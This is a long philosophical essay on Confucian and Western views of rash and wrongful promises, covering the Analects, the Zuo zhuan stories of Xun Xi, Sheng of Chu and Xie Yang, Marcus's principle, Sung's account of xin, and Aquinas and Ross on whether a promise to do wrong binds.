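The objection is more serious because *yi* depends on the situation. According to the University of Idaho's *The Analects*, a set of notes on the book, acting appropriately may sometimes mean breaking a promise. Someone who promises in spring to help with the autumn harvest is trying to judge whether helping will be right before knowing what the situation will be.

Zhu Xi's phrase "think of the end" offers a partial answer. The owner of the cart can't know that a child will fall ill, but he knows that children do, and he can say, "You may have it unless one of the children is ill." People easily build such exceptions into promises. They can't list everything, though, and a promise with enough exceptions is no longer worth having. Beyond that point, it makes sense to blame a speaker only for what he could have found out with reasonable care when he spoke. By this standard, the owner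 of the cart was not at fault, but you were at fault on the telephone, since a single question would have been enough.

This uncertainty also differs from the conflict that follows it. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* distinguishes genuine dilemmas from cases in which a person does not know what is right. When your friend rang, you did not know what was right, but you could have found out by asking him. By the time you had heard the story, more information would not have helped, because you knew that lying was wrong and had already promised to do it.

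But some promises are valuable because people make them before they know what keeping them will require. A patient wants his doctor to promise to keep his secret before he tells her what it is, because the promise makes it safe for him to speak. Couples who marry for better or worse also promise without knowing which it will be, and a vow made only after they found out would give neither of them any security. If the rightness test required people to know exactly what they will have to do, all these promises would fail it.

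A speaker can judge a promise right before making it, even if she doesn't know exactly what it will require, as long as she weighs the whole range of things it might require. A doctor knows roughly what patients confess to. She can judge beforehand that silence is right in nearly all these cases, and tell her patients about the rare exception, such as a plan to kill someone. This is still weighing before promising, and it is more realistic than asking people to judge an act they cannot yet describe.

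Your friend might claim the same allowance, because he too wants your word before he will talk. He would have a reasonable case if he had asked you to keep his story to yourself. But he asked you to vouch for it, so your promise covered any false story he might have told as well as the true ones. You could have seen this before you knew anything about his evening, so you can apply the rightness test on the telephone, and the result is to refuse the promise in that form.

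This remains so if the story turns out to be true. Perhaps your friend really did stay until midnight, and in the morning you only have to say so. You then keep your promise without doing anything wrong, and the two-sided failure never happens. But you were lucky, because you agreed just as carelessly as in the other version. Zhu Xi's argument is best understood as concerning this risk, since otherwise he could not fault a rash promise that happened to end well.

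### Marcus's principle

The American philosopher and logician Ruth Barcan Marcus arrived at similar advice from a question about logic. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), she argued that moral dilemmas are real. Greenspan (1983), discussing Marcus's paper, gives the example of a doctor whose two patients need him equally. He ought to save each but can't save both, and his trouble is more than not knowing which to choose.

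Marcus argued that a moral code can produce such cases without contradicting itself, because rules are consistent as long as people could obey all of them in some possible circumstances. She compared such a code to the rules of a simple card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The players are stuck when a high red card meets a low black one, but with a lucky shuffle they could finish a game without this happening.

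We cannot choose the shuffle, but Marcus held that we have some control over our lives. She argued that we should live, and arrange our institutions, so that our obligations conflict as little as possible. More formally, a person should act so that, whenever she ought to do *x* and ought to do *y*, she can do both. You violated this principle by promising to vouch for your friend, because you were already obliged to tell the employer the truth and could not keep both obligations.

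Marcus's principle is broader than Zhu Xi's advice. It applies to obligations of every kind, including the doctor's, which did not come from a promise. It also applies to institutions, so a hospital that leaves one doctor on duty for two wards bears some blame even if the doctor has been as careful as possible. And it requires people to compare their obligations with one another. If you promise to cook for one friend's wedding and then for another's on the same Saturday, each promise may pass the rightness test on its own, but making the second violates Marcus's principle. Zhu Xi could reply that the second promise is not fitting for someone who has already made the first. That seems right, but the test then has to cover everything else the speaker has taken on, as well as the promised act.

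Marcus and Zhu Xi also differ about blame. Marcus allowed that someone may make two promises in good faith, with good reason to think them compatible, and then find that events have made them conflict. She thought guilt could be appropriate even then, and that it encourages people to arrange their lives better. In Zhu Xi's note, the people who feel regret have been careless. Marcus's account fits the owner of the cart, who was not careless but will still feel that he owes his friend something.

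In other respects Zhu Xi asks for more than Marcus's principle does. *Yi* covers what is fitting as well as what is obligatory, so the rightness test can exclude a promise that creates no conflict of obligations. Someone who promises to flatter a rich man at dinner may not be breaking any duty, and Marcus's principle would give him no reason not to make the promise, but a Confucian would think it unworthy of him.

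Marcus's principle is also more open than Zhu Xi's advice to the complaint that it discourages promising. If the aim were only to have as few conflicts as possible, the easiest way would be to take on as few obligations as possible. Marcus can hardly have wanted that. According to 3:16 AM's *Ruth Barcan Marcus and Modality (7)*, she wanted to explain commitment as well as conflict, and by commitment she meant taking a principle or a promise so seriously that it shapes what a person thinks she is able to do. The essay adds that people with such commitments often face moral conflicts. But her principle provides no standard for deciding which obligations are worth the risk of a conflict. Zhu Xi at least has one, because he tells people to go ahead and speak when the matter is right.

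Marcus believed that people who deny that dilemmas are real lose a motive for avoiding them. If refusing to lie for your friend is simply the right thing to do, you may feel that you have done no harm and can be just as casual about promising next time. But your friend has already told his employer to ring you, and he has to find something else to say by morning. You could have spared him that by asking one question before you said yes.

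## Why do the Analects tell people to act before they speak?

You could easily have given your friend the alibi he wanted, but you would have had to lie to his employer. Many other promises fail because the speaker, though he means well and has promised something good, lacks the time, money or skill to do it. The *Analects* deals with this failure more often than with the one Youzi had in mind. Confucius himself is the speaker in these passages, and he usually advises people to act first and talk about it afterwards.

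### Acting first

In 2.13 the disciple Zigong asks about the *junzi*. Confucius replies in eight characters, 先行其言而後從之, which mean, word for word, "first act his words and after follow it". Early scribes wrote without commas, so the reader has to decide where to pause.

If the reader pauses after "words" (先行其言,而後從之), the *junzi* first carries out his words and then follows them up. He must already have in mind what he will say, but he keeps it to himself until he has done it. If the reader pauses after "act" (先行,其言而後從之), the *junzi* simply acts, and his words follow.

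Pausing after "words" keeps an ordinary phrase together, since the dying minister in the *Guoyu* also uses the verb *xing* for carrying out what he has said. But the reader must then work out how a man follows words he has already carried out. Pausing after "act" makes the end of the sentence easier to understand, because the words follow the deed. The choice makes little difference to the advice, since the deed comes before the speech either way.

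Confucius may have told Zigong to act before speaking because Zigong was a fluent speaker, and fluent speakers need this advice more than hesitant ones. Analects 11.3 lists him and Zai Wo as the disciples who were best at speaking.

Confucius probably did not mean the advice to act before speaking literally, because it would rule out promises. A promise tells somebody about an act before it happens, and a man who always acts first can only report what he has done. If he mends his neighbour's roof without telling her beforehand, she may spend the week looking for a roofer. In 5.26 Confucius says he would like to have the trust of his friends, and friends can hardly manage without making appointments.

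A milder interpretation is that people's earlier acts should back up their later words. In 5.10 Confucius says that he used to hear what people said and trust them to do it, but now he hears what they say and watches what they do. He blames the change on Zai Wo, whom he had found asleep in the daytime. A mason who has built six walls in the village can promise a seventh, and his customer will rely on the six walls at least as much as on the promise. This interpretation goes beyond the eight characters of 2.13, but it is consistent with them, and it still allows people to make plans together.

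### Words that outrun the speaker

Confucius gives a reason in Analects 4.22. He says the ancients did not let their words out, because they were ashamed that they themselves might not catch up (古者言之不出,恥躬之不逮也). The word for "themselves", *gong* (躬), also means the body, and *dai* (逮) means to reach or overtake, so the image is of a person trying to catch up with what he has already said.

The ancients feel this shame before they have failed, while they can still prevent the failure. They may not have really behaved this way. Eno describes Confucius as a champion of early Zhou ways who wanted to recreate that society, so Confucius probably mentions the ancients here to rebuke the talkers of his own day.

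The theme was widespread in the school. Eno places Book 4 in the early core of the *Analects* and thinks it is the least altered book. He suggests that a different branch of the school collected Books 11 to 15 somewhat later, and these contain several more sayings about speech. He presents this as a working model and says scholars disagree about the dating more than they agree. If he is right, two branches of the school thought the advice worth keeping, but Youzi's saying about promises and rightness appears only in Book 1.

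Some of the later sayings give further reasons. In 12.3 the disciple Sima Niu asks about humaneness, and Confucius tells him that a humane person is slow to speak. When Sima Niu asks whether that is all, Confucius replies that a person can hardly speak without hesitating about something that is hard to do. The hesitation comes from knowing what the act involves. Someone who has nursed a sick parent through a winter will pause before offering to nurse another, though a person without that experience may offer at once. In 14.20 Confucius adds that a man who talks without embarrassment will find it hard to do what he says.

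Ease of speech is weak evidence, though. The mason may promise a wall without a moment's hesitation because walls are no trouble to him.

In 13.3 Confucius considers how an official's words affect other people. Zilu asks what he would do first if the ruler of Wei gave him the government, and Confucius answers that he would correct the names of things. If names are wrong, speech does not fit the facts, and then undertakings fail, punishments are misapplied, and the people do not know where to put their hands and feet. He concludes that a *junzi* must be able to carry out whatever he says (言之必可行也). The wording is close to Youzi's "one's words can be kept", with the same *ke* ("can"), but Confucius adds "must" and does not mention rightness. His reason is that people arrange their lives around what an official says, so they suffer much of the harm when he cannot do it.

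Analects 12.12 says that Zilu had no *su* promises (子路無宿諾). *Su* (宿) means "overnight", and on the usual reading Zilu never let a promise wait until the next day. He Yan's commentary takes it as "in advance", so that Zilu avoided promising ahead of time in case something came up. Both habits leave less time between the promise and the act for people to fall ill, run short of money or change their minds.

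Keeping a promise promptly doesn't help if the promise was bad to begin with. If you had been as prompt as Zilu, you would have rung the employer that same night.

### Can I do it, and should I?

In all these sayings, Confucius recommends an ability test, in which the speaker asks before promising whether he can and will do the act. Youzi's condition in 1.13 calls for the rightness test, in which the speaker asks whether the act would be right. A promise can pass either test and fail the other.

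Suppose a clerk in a magistrate's office promises a merchant that he will burn a rival's petition. He can easily do it, and he has never let a friend down. Analects 2.13 and 4.22 give him no reason to hesitate, because he is in no danger of falling short of his words, so the only objection to the promise is that burning the petition is wrong.

Suppose a farmer promises the widow next door that he will give her and her son enough grain to last until spring. Helping her is right and suits his place as a neighbour, so the promise passes the rightness test. But he has only enough grain to feed both households until midwinter. The widow has meanwhile turned down her brother's offer to take her and her son in, and by the new year both families are hungry.

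Whether the farmer can keep his promise is a separate test from whether it is right, because the rightness test concerns the promised act, and feeding the widow would have been entirely right. A Confucian could object that the tests are really one, since rightness covers whatever is fitting and it is hardly fitting to promise grain one does not have, but that objection applies only to making the promise. Keeping the questions apart is also useful because people answer them differently. The farmer has to look in his barn to find out whether he can feed her, and thinking about his duties to neighbours will not tell him.

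The tests do overlap on whether the speaker *will* act. Zhu Xi's muddled man, who agrees to something and refuses the next day because it is wrong, had the strength to do it but would not once he had thought about it. A decent person's wrongful promises therefore tend to fail the ability test too, since his conscience is one of the things that may stop him. For him, Youzi's "can be kept" has a plainer sense than it has for people in general, since someone without such scruples, like the clerk, can be relied on to burn the petition.

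### Sung's matching requirement

Sung argues that people must be as they present themselves, which she calls the matching requirement. This gives us a reason to question the farmer's trustworthiness, and not only his luck or judgment. Part of her evidence comes from Mencius, the fourth-century BCE Confucian thinker, who says in 7B.25 that having the desirable within oneself is called *xin*. Zhu Xi took this to describe a person who truly has goodness.

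Sung sets out four conditions for the requirement to apply.

1. The person presents herself to others, which means she is aware that her words, actions or expressions are available to them.
2. There is a potential audience. From her point of view somebody could take in the presentation, even if nobody actually does.
3. She is in a position to form reasonable expectations of how the audience will take it.
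4. She can reasonably expect the audience to take it positively, so that they will relate to her in some way she thinks good and would not have done otherwise.

The third condition protects people from bizarre misunderstandings. If you write a memo in blue ink and an acquaintance concludes that you consider her your best friend, she cannot accuse you of failing in *xin*. Sung illustrates the fourth with a job applicant who writes "Fluent in Mandarin" on her CV. Her colleagues may never need a Mandarin speaker, but she expects them to rely on her if they do.

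Sung claims only that the four conditions are necessary and leaves open whether there are others. When they hold and a person does not match her presentation, she is not *xin*.

The farmer meets all four conditions. He knows the widow can hear him, he can tell how she will take his offer, and he expects her to be grateful and to rely on him. He also presents himself as having enough grain for two households when he doesn't.

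It would not help the farmer to say he sincerely believed the barn was full. Sung holds that if a person presents herself as having an attribute she lacks, there is a mismatch however sincere she is, because she has presented herself as having it, not merely as believing that she does. Sung's example is someone who sincerely but mistakenly believes she is a devout religious practitioner. In the same way, the farmer has failed in *xin*, although his sincerity clears him of lying to the widow.

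Sung allows that some states may not exist until a person expresses them, so someone who sincerely says "I promise you I will go" may create her intention of going by saying it. Making a promise can therefore create the intention it expresses, but it does not provide the grain or determine what the farmer will want in February, when his own children are complaining.

This standard can seem harsh. Suppose two farmers both checked their barns in the morning and made the same promise of grain at noon. One barn had burned down at eleven without its owner's knowledge, and the other burned down at one. Sung requires a person to have the attribute when she presents herself as having it, so the farmer whose barn burned at eleven was not *xin* and the other was, though they were equally careful. This would be unfair if *xin* measured blame, but it is easier to accept if *xin* describes how far other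 people could safely have depended on someone, because only one barn still held grain at noon.

Sung says that people committed to *xin* need some knowledge of their own dispositions, intentions and abilities, and have to watch these more closely than the impression they are making. In practice, this means checking what they are disposed, intending and able to do before they speak. This extends the ability test from promises to everything a person suggests about herself.

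Like the ability test, her account does not require rightness. Someone who openly holds racist views in front of an audience she expects to like those views is *xin* to that audience. Sung thinks this may be why Confucius warns in 17.8 that *xin* can be dangerous. The clerk with the petition is also *xin* to the merchant.

### Two early texts on saying no

A speaker who applies the ability test will sometimes have to refuse, and people dislike being refused. In the *Biao Ji* chapter (Chinese Text Project) of the *Liji* (禮記, "Record of Rites"), an early collection of texts on ritual, "the Master", meaning Confucius, says that resentment and disaster come to a man who is generous in words but gives nothing real. The *junzi* would therefore rather bear the resentment of a refusal than the *ze* of a promise (與其有諾責也,寧有已怨). *Ze* (責) is a charge against someone, but early writers also used the character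 for "debt", and both senses fit a man who has promised and not delivered.

The Master acknowledges that refusing does some harm, but he judges it the smaller harm. If the farmer had said no in autumn, the widow would have been disappointed and perhaps angry, but she would still have had her brother's offer. By midwinter she has lost that as well. The Master ends with lines from the *Book of Poetry* in which a woman remembers a man's laughter and clear oaths, and how little thought there was that things might turn out otherwise.

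He also wants people to avoid raising hopes by accident. If a *junzi* cannot contribute to a mourner's expenses, he does not ask how much they are. If he cannot give a sick man food, he does not ask what the man would like, and if he cannot put up a visitor, he does not ask where the visitor is staying. Each question sounds like the beginning of an offer, though none is a promise. The Master compares the company of a *junzi* to water and that of a petty man to sweet wine. The advice seems too strict, since a sick man may like being asked, and a person who cannot give him food may know someone who can. A person could ask and say at once how little he has to give.

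Another line from the chapter closely resembles Youzi's saying. The Master says that respect is near to ritual, frugality near to humaneness, and *xin* near to *qing* (恭近禮,儉近仁,信近情). *Qing* (情) here means how things really are, so he relates trustworthiness to fact, while Youzi relates it to rightness. This fits the ability test and Sung's account very well. It also gives a little support to the comparative reading of 1.13, because the three phrases clearly compare virtues rather than set conditions. The parallel is incomplete because Youzi follows each phrase with a result and the Master does not.

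The other text, the *Guanzi* (管子), comes from outside the Confucian school. It is a collection of mostly political writings attributed to Guan Zhong, a minister of the seventh century BCE, though much of it is later. Its *Xing Shi* chapter, on the Chinese Text Project, contains the warning that words which always promise do not deserve trust (必諾之言,不足信也).

The chapter doesn't explain this, but one explanation is that a person's yes is informative only if he sometimes says no. Suppose ten people ask a carter to take a load to market tomorrow, and he has room for six. If he says yes to everyone and then takes the loads of whichever six he happens to reach, each customer has a six in ten chance, the same as if he had said nothing. If he says yes to six and no to four, the six can pack their goods and the four can look for another carter before dark.

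The same chapter ends with advice to rulers that uses Youzi's disputed verb. A ruler does not say what cannot be *fu* (言而不可復者,君不言也) or do what cannot be done again. The pairing with "again" suggests that *fu* here means "repeat", which is closer to the comparative reading's sense than anything in the *Zuo zhuan* passages. But the advice is about what to leave unsaid, so a ruler would have to consider his words before speaking with either sense of the verb.

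People who ask for promises can make refusal easier. The *Guanzi* chapter says not to force people to do what they cannot do, and in the *Biaoji* the Master says that a *junzi* does not shame others for what is beyond them. A farmer who expects the widow to call him mean is more likely to promise grain he doesn't have.

### Does this advice reward silence?

Someone who never promises anything may be useless to the people around him, even though he never falls short of a promise. He would still seem more admirable than the ancients of 4.22 if they were admirable for holding back their words. Suppose the widow has five neighbours who each have a sack of grain to spare but are too careful to say so. She cannot plan on grain that nobody has mentioned, so she sells her loom and leaves the village in November.

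Confucius asks for action as well as restraint in speech. In 4.24 he says that the *junzi* wants to be slow to speak and quick to act, and in 1.14, immediately after Youzi's saying, he praises someone who is diligent in his affairs and careful in what he says. A man who neither talks nor acts follows only half of this advice. In 14.27 the *junzi* is ashamed when his words go beyond his deeds, which he can remedy by doing more as well as by saying less.

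This answers the charge of idleness, but it doesn't help the widow, who needed to know in November whether her neighbours would help. All five might be quick to act and still arrive with a sack each in January, after she has gone.

Other sayings do treat silence as a fault. In 15.8 Confucius says that if you fail to speak with someone worth speaking to, you lose the person. In 16.6 he calls it concealment to stay silent when it is time to speak. Eno counts Book 16 among the very late additions to the *Analects*, so someone in the school may have thought the earlier praise of reticence needed correcting. But both sayings are about conversation in general, and neither obliges anyone to make an offer.

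The *Biaoji* comes closer to stating such a duty, at least for ministers. The Master says that a minister first offers his ruler advice and then commits himself to making good on it. This reverses the order in 2.13, which makes sense because advice is no use after the event. The Master also says that a minister close to the ruler who does not remonstrate is holding his post for gain, while one who remonstrates from a distant post is only flattering. Whether silence is a fault therefore depends on how close the minister is to the ruler. By the same reasoning, the widow's next-door neighbours have a duty to speak to her about their grain that a passing stranger does not have, though the Master applies the point only to government.

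On Sung's account, *xin* (trustworthiness) does not apply to a person who has an attribute but does not present herself as having it. A neighbour who keeps quiet about his spare sack has therefore not failed in trustworthiness, and if he has done wrong, he has failed in kindness.

But silence can also mislead. In one of Sung's examples, Alex and Ben are best friends and both love Cassi. Alex confides in Ben, who doesn't mention his own feelings because he knows Alex would then stop confiding in him. Ben values the friendship and has decided not to pursue Cassi, but Sung concludes that he is not *xin* to Alex. By withholding something crucial, Ben keeps Alex relating to him in a way Alex wouldn't if he knew. Similarly, a neighbour might listen to the widow's plans for the winter and nod whenever she mentions his barn. He has promised nothing, but she has good reason to think he will help.

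So a cautious person cannot make himself trustworthy just by staying silent, but *xin* alone will not make him offer anything. The neighbours would do best to offer less than the farmer did. One of them could say, "You can have two sacks before the new year, and I don't know about after that." He can check that he has two sacks, and she can go to her brother about the rest. None of the sayings explicitly recommends this, but it satisfies Confucius's demand in 13.3 for words that the speaker can carry out.

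A careful neighbour may go further and say he can spare two sacks of grain when he knows he can spare four. There is some support for this in the *Biaoji*, where the Master praises Hou Ji, the legendary founder of Chinese farming, who wanted his deeds to exceed his reputation and called himself merely a man useful to others. On Sung's account, however, presenting oneself as lacking something one has is also a mismatch. If the neighbour understates his grain so that the widow will be more grateful when he brings four sacks, he meets Sung's four conditions and fails in *xin*. His understatement could also harm the widow, who may have sold her loom to buy the other two sacks before he arrives.

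## What should someone do who has already made a wrong promise?

Advice to weigh a promise beforehand comes too late for someone who has already given his word. He must either keep a promise he should not have made or break it, which is the two-sided failure Zhu Xi describes. Several people in the *Zuo zhuan* face roughly this choice and decide differently. Rogacz (2022), in *Sincerity (cheng) as a civic and political virtue in classical confucian philosophy*, dates the book to no later than 350 BCE, which may be as much as three centuries after the earliest case below. Rogacz also cites the historian Yuri Pines, who argues that the book reflects the political thought of the period it describes. The stories are therefore better evidence of how early Chinese writers judged promises than of what anybody said.

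### Xun Xi's promise to a dying duke

Xun Xi is the minister whose question about wanting to *fuyan* and still cherish his life helped to establish what Youzi's verb means. In 651 BCE his ruler, Duke Xian of Jin, was dying and wanted Xi Qi, his favourite wife's young son, to succeed him. The crown prince had killed himself after she accused him of trying to poison the duke, and two other grown sons had fled abroad.

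In the Chinese text on the Chinese Text Project, the duke summons the boy's tutor, Xun Xi, and asks what will become of the little orphan he is leaving in Xun Xi's care. Xun Xi promises to use all the strength of his limbs, and to add loyalty and constancy. He says that if he succeeds, it will be thanks to the duke's spirit, and if he fails, he will follow with his own death. The duke asks what he means by loyalty and constancy. Xun Xi answers that loyalty is doing whatever he knows will benefit the ruling house, and constancy is seeing off the dead and serving the living so that neither has reason to doubt him.

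After the duke died, the minister Li Ke, who wanted to bring back one of the exiled princes, decided to kill Xi Qi. He told Xun Xi first and asked what he would do. Xun Xi said he would die, and Li Ke told him his death would do no good. Xun Xi replied that he had given the late duke his word and could not be of two minds about it, even if dying did no good. He added that other people wanted to be good as much as he did, so he could hardly tell them to stop.

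In the tenth month Li Ke killed the boy. Xun Xi was about to die for him when somebody suggested making the boy's younger half-brother, Zhuo, ruler instead. Xun Xi did so and buried the duke. In the eleventh month Li Ke killed Zhuo at court, and this time Xun Xi died too.

Xun Xi had promised the duke his strength, and his death only if his strength was not enough. He kept the second part of this promise better than the first. Li Ke's warning gave him time to post guards, take the boy out of the capital or bargain for his life, but the story mentions no attempt at any of these. Xun Xi's remark about other people suggests that he saw in Li Ke a loyalty like his own, directed at a different prince. Perhaps he respected that loyalty too much to oppose it, even to protect the boy.

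This promise was less obviously wrong than a promise to give a false alibi. The duke had passed over two older sons for the child of a woman whose accusation had led to the crown prince's death. But the crown prince could no longer inherit, and the duke himself had chosen Xi Qi. The *Spring and Autumn Annals*, the terse chronicle on which the *Zuo zhuan* comments, records that Li Ke killed "his ruler Zhuo", using a verb (*shi*, 弒) for the murder of a ruler by his own people. The chroniclers therefore treated the second boy as a lawful ruler. A stronger objection is that Xun Xi was promising to keep the boy on a throne he would probably lose. Everyone in Jin could see that two grown princes had followers and a child did not. The promise was therefore at least as doubtful by the ability test as by the rightness test.

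### The flaw in white jade

The *Zuo zhuan* often ends a story with a judgement from an unnamed "gentleman" (*junzi*). Here the gentleman quotes a verse saying that a flaw in a white jade tablet can still be ground away, but nothing can be done about a flaw in these words. He then adds four characters, 荀息有焉, literally "Xun Xi had this".

The gentleman's comment can be praise or blame, because he does not explain what Xun Xi had. If it was the poet's respect for words, the gentleman is praising Xun Xi for understanding that he could not take back his promise and dying to keep it. If it was the flaw, Xun Xi's mistake was making the promise, and his death could not repair it.

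Praise seems slightly more likely, because the comment comes directly after Xun Xi dies for his word, and the *Guoyu* ends its version of the story with the remark that he did not eat his words. But the verse fits blame better. The phrase appears in an ode from the *Book of Poetry* and in Zhu Xi's commentary on Book 11 of the *Analects*, according to the Chinese Notes dictionary entry *白圭之玷 báiguī zhī diàn*. In the ode, the lines follow a warning to be careful about what one says. In Analects 11.6, Nan Rong keeps repeating them, and Confucius gives him his niece in marriage. Nan Rong was presumably trying to avoid saying words that could not be mended.

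A later critic reads the verse this way and finds the fault in making the promise. Readers identify the critic as the Song historian Sima Guang (1019–1086), but this is unconfirmed. The argument has force whoever made it. A minister who thought the succession wrong, or likely to get the boy killed, should have told the duke while the duke could still change his mind. By accepting at the bedside, he lost his best chance to prevent the trouble, however brave he was later.

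Xun Xi could have promised less, even if a defender could reply that nobody argues with a dying man and that the child needed a protector whatever the duke decided. If he had sworn only to keep the boy alive, he could have taken him to another state and left the throne to the princes. That promise would have been close to rightness, and he would have had some chance of keeping it.

A man of honour could also refuse outright to give his word. In 481 BCE a nobleman from a neighbouring state offered to bring a town over to Lu, and said he would need no formal covenant if Confucius's disciple Zilu gave him his word. Zilu declined. A colleague asked how it could disgrace him that someone trusted his word more than the covenant of a state with a thousand chariots. Zilu answered that the man was betraying his own ruler, and that to make the man's words good would be to treat the betrayal as right.

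### Sheng of Chu

In 479 BCE, another minister wrongly assumed that a man who kept his promises must have good character. Zixi, the chief minister of Chu, wanted to bring Sheng, a grandson of a king of Chu, home from exile in Wu and post him on the border. Sheng's father, a crown prince driven out by slander, had been put to death in the state of Zheng. Zixi favored this plan because he had heard that Sheng was trustworthy and brave, but the Duke of She, a Chu nobleman who also appears in the *Analects*, had heard that Sheng was deceitful and likely to cause disorder.

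The duke accepted that Sheng liked to make good on his words, but denied that this was trustworthiness. He said that *xin* means keeping close to humaneness and courage means following rightness (周仁之謂信,率義之謂勇). Since Sheng was also looking for men willing to die for him, the duke suspected a private purpose. On Yang and Yang's reading of *fuyan*, the duke thought a man could do everything he said and still lack *xin*.

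Zixi recalled Sheng anyway, and then made him a careless promise. Sheng wanted revenge on Zheng and asked Zixi to attack it. Zixi put him off once but later agreed. But before the army left, Jin attacked Zheng, and Chu went to Zheng's rescue and made a covenant with it. Sheng was furious. He killed Zixi at court and seized the king, then hanged himself after the Duke of She put down the revolt.

The *Zuo zhuan* was compiled after the events it describes, so the duke's foresight is not much evidence that his definition is correct. But the definition does offer a way out of the two-sided failure. If *xin* requires closeness to humaneness, then someone who drops a cruel promise is not giving up *xin*. Youzi's wording is more cautious, because he says what happens when *xin* is close to rightness, which allows for *xin* that is not.

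The duke's definition also leaves out what happens to people who relied on the promise. Suppose one of Sheng's followers had sold his farm and joined him because Sheng always kept his word. If Sheng had called off the revolt the night before, he would have done right, but the follower would still have been without his farm. We need some way to say that Sheng had let him down, even if we don't want to call Sheng untrustworthy for refusing to murder a minister.

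### Xie Yang gives his word and breaks it

Unlike Xun Xi, Xie Yang broke his word, and he defended himself at length. In 595 BCE Chu besieged the city of Song, whose people asked Jin for help. A Jin adviser told his ruler that even a long whip does not reach the horse's belly, and Jin decided not to fight. According to the Chinese Text Project's text for 594 BCE, the ruler still sent Xie Yang to tell Song that the whole Jin army was on its way and that it should not surrender.

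The people of Zheng caught Xie Yang and handed him over to Chu. The king of Chu offered him a large bribe to reverse the message. He refused at first, but agreed when the king pressed him a third time. The king's men put him on a tower cart to call to the city, but he shouted the message his own ruler had given him.

The king was about to kill Xie Yang and told him he had only himself to blame, because he had broken his agreement. Xie Yang replied that a ruler shows rightness by giving proper commands, and a minister shows trustworthiness by carrying them out. Rightness does not allow two trusts, he said, and trustworthiness does not allow two commands (義無二信,信無二命). He was already under one command, so by bribing him the king had shown that he did not understand what a command was. Xie Yang said he had agreed only so that he could deliver the message, and he was content to die now that he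 had done it. The king let him go.

Xie Yang's principle that a later promise cannot cancel an earlier duty is sensible. If a man has rented his boat to one fisherman for the summer, promising it to another does not release him from the first agreement. The principle explains why Xie Yang was right not to deliver Chu's message, but it does not excuse him for saying that he would. He never intended to keep the promise, so he was lying to the king, and he needs a separate defence for lying to an enemy who had captured him.

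His account of rightness is also thin. He identifies it with a ruler's commands, and his ruler had commanded him to deceive a starving city. When Song sent a man to the Chu camp to make terms, he reported that the people were exchanging children to eat and splitting bones for fuel. We can't know how much of this they would have been spared if Xie Yang had told them that no army was coming. But the people of Song relied on his words more than the king did, and he never mentions them in his speech.

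A story from 496 BCE is closer to the problem of a wrong promise, because the promised act was a murder. The crown prince of Wei told his follower Xi Yangsu to kill his father's wife when the prince looked round. Xi Yangsu agreed. At the audience the prince looked round three times, but Xi Yangsu did not move. The wife saw the prince's face and ran off screaming. Xi Yangsu later explained that he had agreed because the prince would have killed him for refusing, and had not acted because the prince would have blamed him for the murder. He quoted a proverb that people are protected by trustworthiness, and said that he kept faith with rightness (吾以信義也).

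His defence is better than Xie Yang's because it rests on what he had promised to do, not only on whom he had promised first. But he did nothing to save her except stand still. If the prince had brought a second, more obedient follower, she would have died.

### Does a promise to do wrong bind at all?

Mencius says that a great person need not keep his word but does what is right, and in Analects 13.20 Confucius ranks people who insist on keeping their word well below the best. Neither passage settles whether someone who breaks a wrong promise still has something to regret or make up for. Western philosophers have addressed that question directly, and two of their positions are useful here.

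The first position is that a promise to do wrong never binds. Thomas Aquinas held in the thirteenth century that someone who promises something clearly unlawful does wrong in promising and does well to change his mind. One argument compares a promise to a gift. By promising, I give you a claim on what I do, and I can give you one only on what is mine to decide. I have no right to lie to your employer, so I cannot give you a claim to that lie, just as I cannot give you my neighbour's horse.

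The second position is that such a promise does bind, but weightier considerations override it. This develops W. D. Ross's idea that every promise creates a duty that other duties can outweigh. Ross's example was breaking a promise in order to relieve someone else's distress. He thought the promiser should then feel compunction, though not shame, and should somehow make it up to the person he had disappointed. On this view, someone who breaks a promise to do something wrong still owes the other person something, because the duty remains even when it is outweighed.

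If a promise always gives some reason to do the promised act, as the second position holds, then a hired killer has a reason to kill his victim that he did not have before he took the job, and a solemn oath should give him a stronger one. Most people would say that his promise gives him no reason at all. A defender can answer that the reason is real but much weaker than the reason not to kill. That avoids the conclusion that he should kill, but it is still odd to give his promise any weight.

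The first position seems too convenient for the person who breaks his word. Suppose a steward promises a carpenter ten oaks from his master's wood, letting him think the steward owns them. The carpenter turns down other timber and hires two men to cut the oaks. Handing them over would be theft, so the steward must not do it. But if he tells the carpenter that he owes him nothing because the promise was never binding, he is using his wrongful promise as an excuse to leave the carpenter with the losses it caused.

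A supporter of the first position can agree that the steward owes the carpenter something, but explain this without appealing to the promise. The steward misled the carpenter and caused him a loss, and people should repair the losses they cause by misleading others. An advantage of this explanation is that it also predicts when nothing is due. In the earlier case of the clerk who promised a merchant that he would burn a rival's petition, the merchant knew what he was asking for. If the clerk changes his mind, he should return any money he took, but it is hard to believe that he owes the merchant anything more, as he might if the promise itself created a debt.

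For seriously wrong acts, the first position gives the better account, as long as it keeps these other duties. It does less well with small wrongs. If the fib about the surprise party is a little wrong, the first position makes your promise to tell it worthless, though most people would feel that the promise mattered. A rule that voids promises only above some level of wrongness would fix this, but someone has to set that level, and it is usually the promiser.

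A further danger in letting promisers decide is that people can't rely on someone who excuses himself from every promise he comes to think wrong. Confucius's disciple Zigong made a similar point in 483 BCE, when the state of Wu asked Lu to renew an existing covenant. Speaking for Lu, he replied that a covenant was supposed to be unchangeable, and that if they could still change it, making one every day would do no good. He added, with a pun, that if a covenant could be warmed up again, it could also go cold. This danger doesn't show that promisers must keep wrongful promises, but it is a good reason for them to ask others before deciding that a promise is wrong.

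He also has to distinguish a wrong promise from one that merely goes against his interests. In 635 BCE the ruler of Jin besieged the town of Yuan after telling his troops to bring food for three days. When the time ran out, spies reported that Yuan was about to surrender, and his officers asked him to wait. He refused. In Rogacz's account he called reliability the jewel of a state and said that he would lose more than he gained if he took Yuan but gave up his reliability. He expected to lose the town by leaving, but leaving wronged nobody, so he was still bound by his promise under either philosophical position.

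### Release, warning and amends

Someone who has made a wrong promise often has more options than keeping it or breaking it, though Xun Xi and Xie Yang both treated those as the only two. Suppose it is still the evening your friend called about the burglary, and you have decided not to lie for him.

You can first ask your friend to release you. He may well refuse, but asking gives him a chance to reconsider a lie he may have suggested in a panic. He has to know why you are asking, since getting released by pretending to be ill would be another deception. His release affects only what you owe him, so if you had already told the employer the false story, you would still have to correct it.

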